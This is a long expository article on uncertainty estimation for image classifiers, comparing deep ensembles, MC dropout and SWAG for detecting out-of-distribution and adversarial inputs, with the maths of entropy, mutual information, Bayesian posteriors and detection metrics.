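# Deep ensembles versus single-network uncertainty methods for detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

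## What does it mean for a classifier to know that an input should not be trusted?

Uncertainty estimation tries to give each output of a model a number for how far a user should rely on it. For an image classifier, this number matters most in two situations. The input may be of a kind the training data did not cover, as when an animal classifier receives a photograph of a house number. Or someone may have altered the input on purpose, usually too slightly to notice, to make the classifier get it wrong. In both situations, an ordinary network still returns one of its usual classes, often with high confidence.

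The literature often discusses five methods for better recognizing inputs that should not be trusted. Deep ensembles train several networks separately and compare their predictions. MC dropout and SWAG draw variants of one trained network and compare their predictions. DUQ and SNGP train one network whose uncertainty is meant to grow with distance from the training data.

A classifier "knows" that an input should not be trusted only in a figurative sense. Researchers measure whether a number computed from the network tends to be higher for untrustworthy inputs than for ordinary ones, and the difficulty is finding a number that does this well. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, formalizes this with a scoring function S and a threshold λ, where the detector flags every input x with S(x) ≥ λ.

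### Confidence and the decision boundary

The obvious candidate is the network's own confidence. A classifier with K classes computes K real numbers for an input, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. With two classes, confidence is 0.5 on the boundary and rises on either side. Training places the boundary between the classes in the training data but constrains it very little elsewhere, so an input can be far from the boundary merely because it is far from all the training examples.

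*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 1. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and most image classifiers of the period used it. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are only finitely many. Each logit then changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit, and the softmax pushes the confidence towards 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have the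 same linear coefficients in that region, which is a mild condition.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover images, but measurements on images show a similar but weaker effect. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and got a mean confidence of 91%.

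The classifier gave real digits even higher confidence than the noise images behind that last figure, and a random test digit scored above a random noise image about 90% of the time. Softmax confidence can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when it is misleading as a probability, which is why it remains the baseline for judging other scores.

Softmax confidence can miss out-of-distribution inputs, which is easiest to see in two dimensions. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, trained a classifier on two interlocking crescents of points and placed three out-of-distribution clusters around them. Softmax confidence detected the out-of-distribution points on or near the decision boundary and missed the rest. A score based on distance from the training data detected only the cluster farthest away.

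### Unfamiliar inputs and altered inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the one that produced the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier work had not formally defined the term. They define a distribution as OOD relative to the training distribution if some region of the space holds nearly all of its probability and nearly none of the training distribution's. A car is OOD for a classifier of animals, but they don't count a blurred dog as OOD because "dog" is still one of the available answers. This convention doesn't quite fit the formal definition, since a heavily blurred dog may be just as improbable under the training data as a car. A change of class is usually called semantic shift, and a change in the appearance of a familiar class is called covariate shift. Most OOD benchmarks test semantic shift.

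*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but receives a different class. The two common measures of closeness are the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

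*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) adopts a popular hypothesis that natural images lie near a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, called the data manifold, and that adversarial changes push an image off it. If so, adversarial examples are also OOD inputs, though very close to the manifold, which would explain why one score could catch both. The hypothesis could be true of some attacks and false of others, and the interpretation of much of the later evidence depends on whether it holds.

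### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

Detection means flagging an input as untrustworthy, whatever class the model gives it. A system can do this without being adversarially robust, which means still giving the right class after an attacker has altered the input, and it can also be robust without being able to detect such inputs.

Carlini and Wagner re-implemented a defence that provides detection without robustness. It adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier of the ten digits and trains the network to use it. When the attack ignored the defence, the network put 98.5% of the altered digits in the eleventh class and gave the correct digit for less than 1%. That might be enough for a bank that only wants to stop altered cheques, but not for a system that has to read the number. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels, provides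 robustness without detection, since the network tries to classify attacked images correctly but does not flag them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, puts the best such result on CIFAR-10 at the time at about 79% correct under any attack within an L∞ budget of 4/255.

Rejecting altered images and classifying them correctly are much more closely related goals when the defence has to hold against every possible alteration. Tramèr counts a detector as robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance ε. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that is robust within ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the altered image and returns its label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the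 altered image for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct by the definition of a robust detector. One can also turn a classifier that is robust within ε/2 into a detector that is robust within ε, with some loss of accuracy on clean images.

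The search is far too slow to run on a deep network, but Tramèr argues that the result still matters because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier more robust. The limit, on this argument, seems to be data, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim to detect everything within 8/255 therefore deserves as much doubt as a claim to classify everything correctly within 4/255. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than the best known. This is a strong reason to suspect that the tests were too easy.

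### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. If the task is to predict the toss of a fair coin, the best answer is 50:50, and more data will not improve it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which leaves many different settings of the network's weights equally plausible. More data should reduce it. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, while the aleatoric uncertainty of individual images hardly changed.

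Epistemic uncertainty seems to be the right kind to use for detection. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous, but it is neither out-of-distribution nor adversarial, so flagging it would be a false alarm. However, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives.

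To measure the two kinds separately one needs several predictions for the same input. Let M members (separate networks, or sampled variants of one) give the probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_M$, and let $\bar p$ be their average. The entropy of a probability vector p over C classes is

$$H[p] = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Four measures follow from it.

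Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, $H[\bar p]$. It mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies and stands for the aleatoric part:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

Mutual information is the difference, and stands for the epistemic part:

$$MI = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

The name comes from information theory. The quantity is the amount one would expect to learn about the network's weights from being told the true label of this input, which is little if the members already agree. The fourth measure compares the members directly, pair by pair, through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

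$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_i(c)\,\log\frac{p_i(c)}{p_j(c)}$$

Two members and two classes are enough to see how the measures come apart. In every row below the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5).

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Average pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.879 |
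| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.001, 0.999) | 0.693 | 0.008 | 0.685 | 3.446 |

Predictive entropy is 0.693 nats in all these cases, so it cannot distinguish disagreement between confident members from uncertainty that all members share. Mutual information can, but it is almost zero for the pair (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), even though the members pick different classes. Gillis and Trappenberg report this insensitivity to vague but distinct predictions as a known criticism. Average pairwise KL is always at least as large as mutual information and has no upper limit. This makes it more sensitive to such differences, but a single member that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate the score.

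One property of mutual information matters a great deal for attacks. Entropy is never negative, so the term subtracted in its definition can only make it smaller, and therefore

$$MI \le H[\bar p]$$

If the averaged prediction is (0.99, 0.01), predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, and mutual information cannot exceed that however much the ensemble members disagree. Smith and Gal point out that an attack that pushes the average towards one confident class therefore lowers both measures, even if it wasn't designed to target either. Average pairwise KL divergence has no such limit, because a member's probability for a class can shrink towards zero with hardly any effect on the average, but whether that helps in practice has to be tested.

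Comparing papers requires some care with the term "epistemic". In *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) compared all five methods, along with a Bayesian neural network, on both OOD and adversarial inputs. They use average pairwise KL as one measure of epistemic uncertainty. They also call predictive entropy "epistemic", although they note that it rises for ambiguous inputs too.

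A more basic objection is that no measure in the table captures what OOD detection is meant to determine. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with confidence if the airplane has whatever feature separates cats from dogs. Averaging over ensemble members does not remove the problem in principle, since every member learned from the same two classes. The usual hope is that epistemic uncertainty will be low inside the training set and high outside it (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). The same lecture notes show pictures of clothing that a digit classifier with MC dropout labeled as digits with near certainty. The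 objection seems logically right, but it leaves open how often uncertainty behaves as hoped anyway, and finding out requires an evaluation metric.

### Scoring a detector

Any threshold involves a trade-off between missing abnormal inputs and flagging normal ones. If abnormal inputs are the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random abnormal input scores as more uncertain than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

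AUROC values below 0.5 are possible and informative. When Hein and colleagues attacked their ordinary CIFAR-10 network and used its confidence as the detector, the AUROC was 0.034. This means the network was almost always more confident on an adversarial image than on a normal one.

AUROC does not reflect how rare abnormal inputs are. If one input in a thousand is abnormal, even a detector that catches 95% of them at a false positive rate of 5% raises about fifty false alarms for every true one. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) does reflect this, because precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are abnormal. But AUPR also depends on the mix of inputs in the test, so figures from tests with different mixes are not comparable. A detector that guesses at random always has an AUROC of 0.5, but its AUPR equals the share of positives in the test.

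The third common metric is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). Unlike AUROC, it depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ on this. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of the normal ones.

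The choice of OOD data often matters more than the choice of metric. Near OOD data have classes similar to the training classes, while far OOD data differ in both content and general appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues treat CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects, as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for them to separate near from far by meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how difficult they were to detect. Any gap in detection performance between near and far data on that benchmark is therefore partly a result of the sorting.

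The gap appears on CIFAR-10 and persists with recent detectors. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a detector based on CLIP, a large model pretrained on images with captions. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, it reports an AUROC of 1.000 for MNIST digits and 0.918 for CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 is 37%. An extreme case from Li and colleagues suggests why. They trained a network only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. That training doesn't reward features that separate dogs from cats, and a detector using distance in the network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

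### What the attacker knows

A detector's score on adversarial inputs also depends on what the attacker knew and tried to do. Attacks usually use gradient descent. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the network's output, nudges all the pixels in the harmful direction, and repeats this while keeping the input within a set distance of the original. The attacker therefore needs a network to compute gradients on.

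| What the attacker has | What the attacker does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| No idea that a detector exists | Fools the classifier and makes no effort to look normal | Zero-knowledge attack |
| Access to the target's outputs, or similar training data, but no weights | Trains a substitute model, attacks that, and applies the result to the target | Transfer attack, a form of black-box attack |
| The target's weights | Computes gradients on the target itself | White-box attack |
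| The weights and the uncertainty score | Searches for an input that gets the wrong class and a low score together | Adaptive or perfect-knowledge attack |

The rows overlap because an attacker can know about the classifier without knowing about the detector, and the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists the two kinds of knowledge separately. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, for example, has the classifier's weights but does not know about the detector. Penrod and colleagues tested a weaker attacker that queried the target, trained a substitute on its outputs and did not account for the uncertainty score. Transfer attacks work because an adversarial example for one network often fools another, even one trained on different data.

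The digit classifier with the eleventh class shows how much the last row can change. The defence caught 98.5% of attacks when attackers ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For deep ensembles, MC dropout, SWAG, DUQ and SNGP, the third row is especially close to the fourth, because the classifier itself produces the uncertainty score. An attacker who has the weights and knows the method can therefore compute the score.

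## How do deep ensembles, MC dropout and SWAG obtain uncertainty from many predictions?

Mutual information and average pairwise KL are both computed from several predictions for the same input, so their values depend on which networks make those predictions. The standard Bayesian approach is to use every possible network, weighted by how plausible it is given the training data. Nobody can compute that average for a deep network, so deep ensembles, MC dropout and SWAG use a few networks instead, which they choose in very different ways.

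### The Bayesian ideal

Write w for all the weights of a network together, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The prior p(w) is a distribution over weight settings, chosen before seeing any data and usually a broad Gaussian. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which measures how plausible each weight setting is after seeing the data:

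$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

The prediction for a new input x is then an average over all weight settings, known as the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw$$

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) points out that ordinary training amounts to replacing the whole posterior with a single point at the best weights found. This matters because a modern network has far more weights than the data can determine, and many settings of those weights fit the training images about equally well. Their predictions mostly agree on an animal but have no common reason to agree on a house number, so the average prediction there should be uncertain.

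*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The integral covers every weight setting, with one dimension per weight, and has no closed-form solution. For a network with a million weights, even a grid with two values per weight would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations.

Sampling methods avoid the denominator because they only need to compare how plausible different weight settings are. The most faithful of them is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior surface and records where it goes. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on a small 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations over the full training set, and the whole run took as much computation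 as 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training. Even so, nobody can prove that the samples covered the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and did not propose HMC for practical use.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a recipe that needs almost no change to normal training:

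1. Give each of M networks with the same architecture its own random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order, using a proper scoring rule as the loss.
3. Optionally, add an adversarial version of each training example.
4. At test time, run all M networks on the input and average their probabilities.

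A scoring rule grades a predicted distribution against the label that actually occurs. It is proper if the true probabilities have a better expected score than any other prediction. Suppose that class A is correct 70% of the time for some kind of input. Under the logarithmic score, a prediction of 0.7 for class A scores −0.611 on average, compared with −0.765 for 0.9 and −0.693 for 0.5, so the true probability scores best. Accuracy is not a proper score, because every prediction above 0.5 is right equally often. The usual cross-entropy loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so most classifiers are already trained with a proper score. However, the guarantee covers only inputs like those in the training data. If no house numbers appear there, training with a proper score does not push the network to be uncertain about them.

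Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a random resample of the data to make the members differ. A resample the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling hurt performance. Random starting weights and random data order produced enough variety without it.

The optional step uses the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss:

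$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(w, x, y)\big)$$

With ε at 1% of the input range, pixel values on a 0 to 255 scale move by 2.55. The network then trains on both x and x′ with the same label y. This adversarial training is meant to smooth the predictions around each training point and isn't presented as a defense against attacks. Much later work omits it, and "deep ensemble" now usually means just a set of independently trained networks. If the full recipe is robust to attacks, that robustness could come from the adversarial training rather than from having several members.

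### MC dropout

To reduce overfitting, dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Normally, all units are active at test time, and the weights are scaled down to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left dropout on at test time. Their method, Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, runs the same input through the network T times, each with a new random mask, and treats the T outputs as the predictions of T ensemble members. If the network already uses dropout, this requires no retraining, and the T passes can run in parallel.

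Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure as variational inference, which turns the impossible integral into an optimisation problem. One picks a family of simple distributions q(w), finds the one closest to the posterior, and samples from that. In dropout's case, q describes weight matrices whose columns are randomly set to zero:

$$W = A\,\mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here A is the matrix that training adjusts and z is the random mask. Closeness means the KL divergence from q to the posterior. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

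$$-\int q(w)\,\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,dw \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

because the two expressions differ only by the logarithm of the troublesome denominator, which does not depend on q. One random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, and that estimate is just the usual training loss with dropout. The second term reduces approximately to a penalty on large weights, the "weight decay" that most training includes anyway. Ordinary dropout training therefore already minimises this objective. (Strictly, the posterior in question belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions that the network approximates.)

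The objective has a well-known bias, which comes from the direction of the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = \int q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\,dw$$

The integrand is weighted by q. The logarithm is very large where q puts probability but the posterior has almost none, so the penalty there is severe. Any region q misses contributes nothing, even if the posterior has plenty of probability there, and q is penalized only modestly for being too concentrated elsewhere.

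If the posterior over a single weight is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5, a q that matches one mode and ignores the other has a divergence of 0.69. The best Gaussian centred at 0 has a divergence of about 3.3, because it puts much of its probability where the posterior has very little. Minimising the divergence therefore favours a q that covers a single mode. That q has a variance of 1, while the true posterior has a variance of 26, so samples from q would greatly understate the uncertainty about the weight.

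It is less obvious whether this applies to dropout, because Gal and Ghahramani describe the dropout distribution as highly multimodal. Each column of weights is either zero or its learned value, and combining these choices over a whole layer gives a great many separate points. But all those points are copies of one learned matrix A with some columns set to zero. They are modes of the approximation and need not match the solutions that another training run would find. How much their predictions differ has to be measured.

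Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave another reason to doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. Any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, but practitioners often fix the dropout rate in advance. A network with a rate of 0.5 drops about half its units in each pass, whether it was trained on a thousand images or a million. They found it more plausible to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, which partly motivated them to try ensembles of separate networks.

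### SWAG

Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) gets its variety from the path of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), rather than from random masks as dropout does. SGD is the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and continue training with a constant, fairly high learning rate. The weights then keep moving around the solution instead of settling, and the region they cover roughly indicates which weights are plausible.

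In their CIFAR experiments, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and took a snapshot $w_i$ of the weights once per epoch after epoch 160. From T snapshots SWAG computes a running mean and a variance for each weight:

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i^2 - \bar w^2\right)$$

If a weight takes the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in three snapshots, its mean is 1.0, its mean square is 1.027 and its variance is 0.027. Storing the running mean and mean square of every weight takes only as much memory as two extra copies of the network's weights.

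Separate variances cannot record how weights move together. Two weights might always change in opposite directions, so that their sum hardly varies. Sampling them independently would often raise both at once and produce a network that training never visited. SWAG therefore also stores the last R deviations of the snapshots from the running mean, as the columns of a matrix B. A new member is

$$\tilde w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\,z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}\,B\,z_2$$

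where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers, $z_1$ with one entry per weight and $z_2$ with R entries. The factors of one half under the square roots are there because both terms already include the variance of the weights. Maddox and colleagues drew 30 such members at test time and averaged their predictions. If the network uses batch normalisation (layers that rescale signals using averages over the data), those averages have to be recomputed for every member, which adds a pass over at least part of the training data.

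The theory that motivated SWAG relates the movement of SGD to the shape of the posterior, but Maddox and colleagues found that its assumptions fail for deep networks. Their measurements still support SWAG along the directions in which SGD moved most, where the posterior was close to Gaussian and its width tracked SWAG's variances. But those are very few of the millions of directions available, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a random direction.

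They also compared SWAG with deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, using negative log-likelihood, the average of minus the log probability given to the correct class (lower is better). One SWAG model scored 0.660, an ensemble of three ordinary networks 0.692 and an ensemble of five 0.648. So SWAG nearly matched five networks with about a fifth of the training. Three SWAG models together scored 0.618, the best of the four, which suggests sampling around a solution and training from several starts provide partly different benefits. All four scores are for test images from the classes the networks were trained on, and they may not carry over to images from other classes.

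Wilson and Izmailov turned the combination into a method called MultiSWAG. It repeats SWAG from several random starts and gives each resulting Gaussian equal weight. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes the result as a mixture:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathcal{N}(w;\, \bar w_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Training MultiSWAG takes no longer than training an ensemble of J networks, since its snapshots come from the same J runs. Testing takes longer because Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian. On heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a clearly better likelihood than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. On mildly blurred images, its advantage was largest with only a few runs.

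| Method | Source of the members | Training runs | Passes per test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Separate runs from random starts | M (often 5) | M |
| MC dropout | Random masks on one network | 1 | T |
| SWAG | A Gaussian fitted to the path of one run | 1 | One per sample (often 30) |
| MultiSWAG | A Gaussian fitted to each of several runs | J | 20 per run in Wilson and Izmailov's tests |

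### One solution or several

The training loss defines a landscape in which each point is a weight setting and the height is the loss at that point. Training moves downhill into a low region, or basin, which corresponds to a mode of the posterior. SWAG samples weights around one solution, and MC dropout perturbs one solution. A deep ensemble uses one point from each of several basins, and MultiSWAG uses many points from each.

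Wilson and Izmailov argue that separate basins matter more. The Bayesian model average is a sum over predictions, so a member that fits the data well but predicts the same thing as an existing member adds almost nothing. With only a few members, it makes sense to look for plausible parameter settings that make different predictions, even if they are not a faithful random sample from the posterior.

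They tested the idea on a toy regression problem small enough for 200 HMC chains to give a near-exact prediction. An ensemble of 50 networks was properly uncertain in the gaps between clusters of data, but a standard variational method, which treats every weight as an independent Gaussian, was far too confident there. Adding ensemble members brought the prediction closer to the HMC prediction, while adding variational samples made almost no difference. The test supports the argument against this variational approximation, but it did not include MC dropout or SWAG.

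### How different the members are

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They measured how closely the weight vectors of pairs of networks aligned and how often their predicted classes differed.

They compared independent training runs with snapshots from a single run and with samples taken around one solution. They took these samples in four ways: along random directions in weight space, with dropout masks, from a Gaussian with an independent variance for each weight, and from a Gaussian along the few directions in which the weights had moved most. The last two resemble the two parts of SWAG's covariance.

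A bad network disagrees with a good one simply by making mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided disagreement by the sampled network's error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Their formula implies that two ten-class classifiers with 90% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 19% of images. Independently trained networks disagreed less than networks with independent errors would, but they combined accuracy and disagreement much better than samples from any of the four neighbourhoods. Those samples could differ more from the original solution only by becoming less accurate. The gap between the independently trained networks and the samples grew with harder datasets and stronger networks.

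Weights sampled from a neighbourhood of the original weights could lie far from them and still produce nearly the same predictions, so distance in weight space was a poor measure of how much predictions differed.

In the experiment most relevant to detection, Fort and colleagues showed images of house numbers (SVHN) to networks trained on CIFAR-10. They drew five members from each source and computed the divergence of their predictions from the average prediction, which equals mutual information up to a constant factor.

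| Source of the five members | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along five main directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent variances | 0.034 |

On house numbers, independent runs disagreed more than four times as much as samples from the better of the two Gaussians. SWAG would probably do better than these Gaussians, because Fort and colleagues fitted them to the last part of ordinary training, while SWAG keeps the learning rate high so that the weights spread out. A detector also needs the members to disagree much less on ordinary images than on house numbers.

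Fort and colleagues also separated the two sources of randomness in an ensemble, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Varying the starting weights added more variety than varying the data order, and varying both added the most. When both were fixed, networks trained on a TPU were identical, but small numerical differences on a GPU made the predictions diverge somewhat.

However, earlier work had found that the basins are not isolated: a straight line between two trained solutions crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path of low loss usually connects them. Fort and colleagues confirmed this and found that predictions change along the path while accuracy hardly does. A single connected low-loss region can therefore contain quite different functions.

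Izmailov and colleagues later found stronger evidence of the same thing with HMC. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so if the basins were isolated, several chains together should give more varied predictions than one. A standard diagnostic showed almost no such difference for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. With the same amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

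*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) tried to build good ensembles whose members all stay in one basin. Without information from other basins, these ensembles remained clearly worse than deep ensembles. But when the members learned to imitate networks from other basins (a technique called distillation) while staying in their own, the gap almost closed for convolutional networks. A single basin evidently contains enough variety for a good ensemble, but the only method in the study that found it had to train networks in the other basins first.

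The measurements of Fort and colleagues accurately describe sampling methods that take little compute, since a few dropout masks or Gaussian samples do stay close to one function. They do not establish that one region of weight space contains no substantially different functions, or that variety is the reason ensembles do well. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) cites experiments by Abe and co-workers in which a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble had equally good uncertainty estimates.

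### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is correct, and averages over many settings only because the data have not yet identified the correct one. An ensemble combines models into a predictor more powerful than any of them, which can help even when none of the models is correct.

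Wilson and Izmailov reply that this is true of some ensembles but not of deep ensembles, whose members all have the same architecture and fit the same data. As data accumulate and the posterior narrows to one solution, the members should converge on it, as the Bayesian average would. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) similarly treats the ensemble as an approximate posterior made of spikes at several local optima. A true posterior gives a broad basin more probability than a narrow one. The ensemble may not reproduce this weighting, because it counts every run equally and how often training lands in a basin need not match that basin's posterior probability.

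Izmailov and colleagues checked directly how close the approximation is by comparing several methods' predictions with those of HMC on CIFAR-10. They measured agreement, the share of test images on which the top class is the same, and total variation, the average gap between the predicted probabilities (zero if they are identical).

| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
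| SGLD, a cheap sampler that adds noise to training | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference with independent Gaussians | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The deep ensemble, though supposedly non-Bayesian, came closer to the Bayesian predictions than standard variational inference did, and about as close as SGLD, which is designed for Bayesian inference. It still fell some way short of the agreement between HMC chains, and it used ten times the recommended number of members.

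The theoretical papers reach opposite verdicts, mainly because they allow different things to count as Bayesian. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe both approaches as ways to choose a distribution Q over weights that minimises

$$\int \ell(w)\,dQ(w) + \lambda\,D(Q, P)$$

where ℓ is the training loss, P a fixed reference distribution, D a measure of how far Q departs from P, and λ the strength of that penalty. With the negative log-likelihood as ℓ, KL divergence as D and λ = 1, the unique solution is the ordinary posterior, and P is the prior. Without the penalty there is no unique solution. If two weight settings have the same lowest loss, a 50:50 mixture of them is exactly as good as a 90:10 mixture or either one alone, so nothing determines how much weight each should get. As Loaiza-Ganem and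 colleagues summarise the verdict, ensembles are not Bayesian on this account unless the members train jointly with an added term that pushes them apart.

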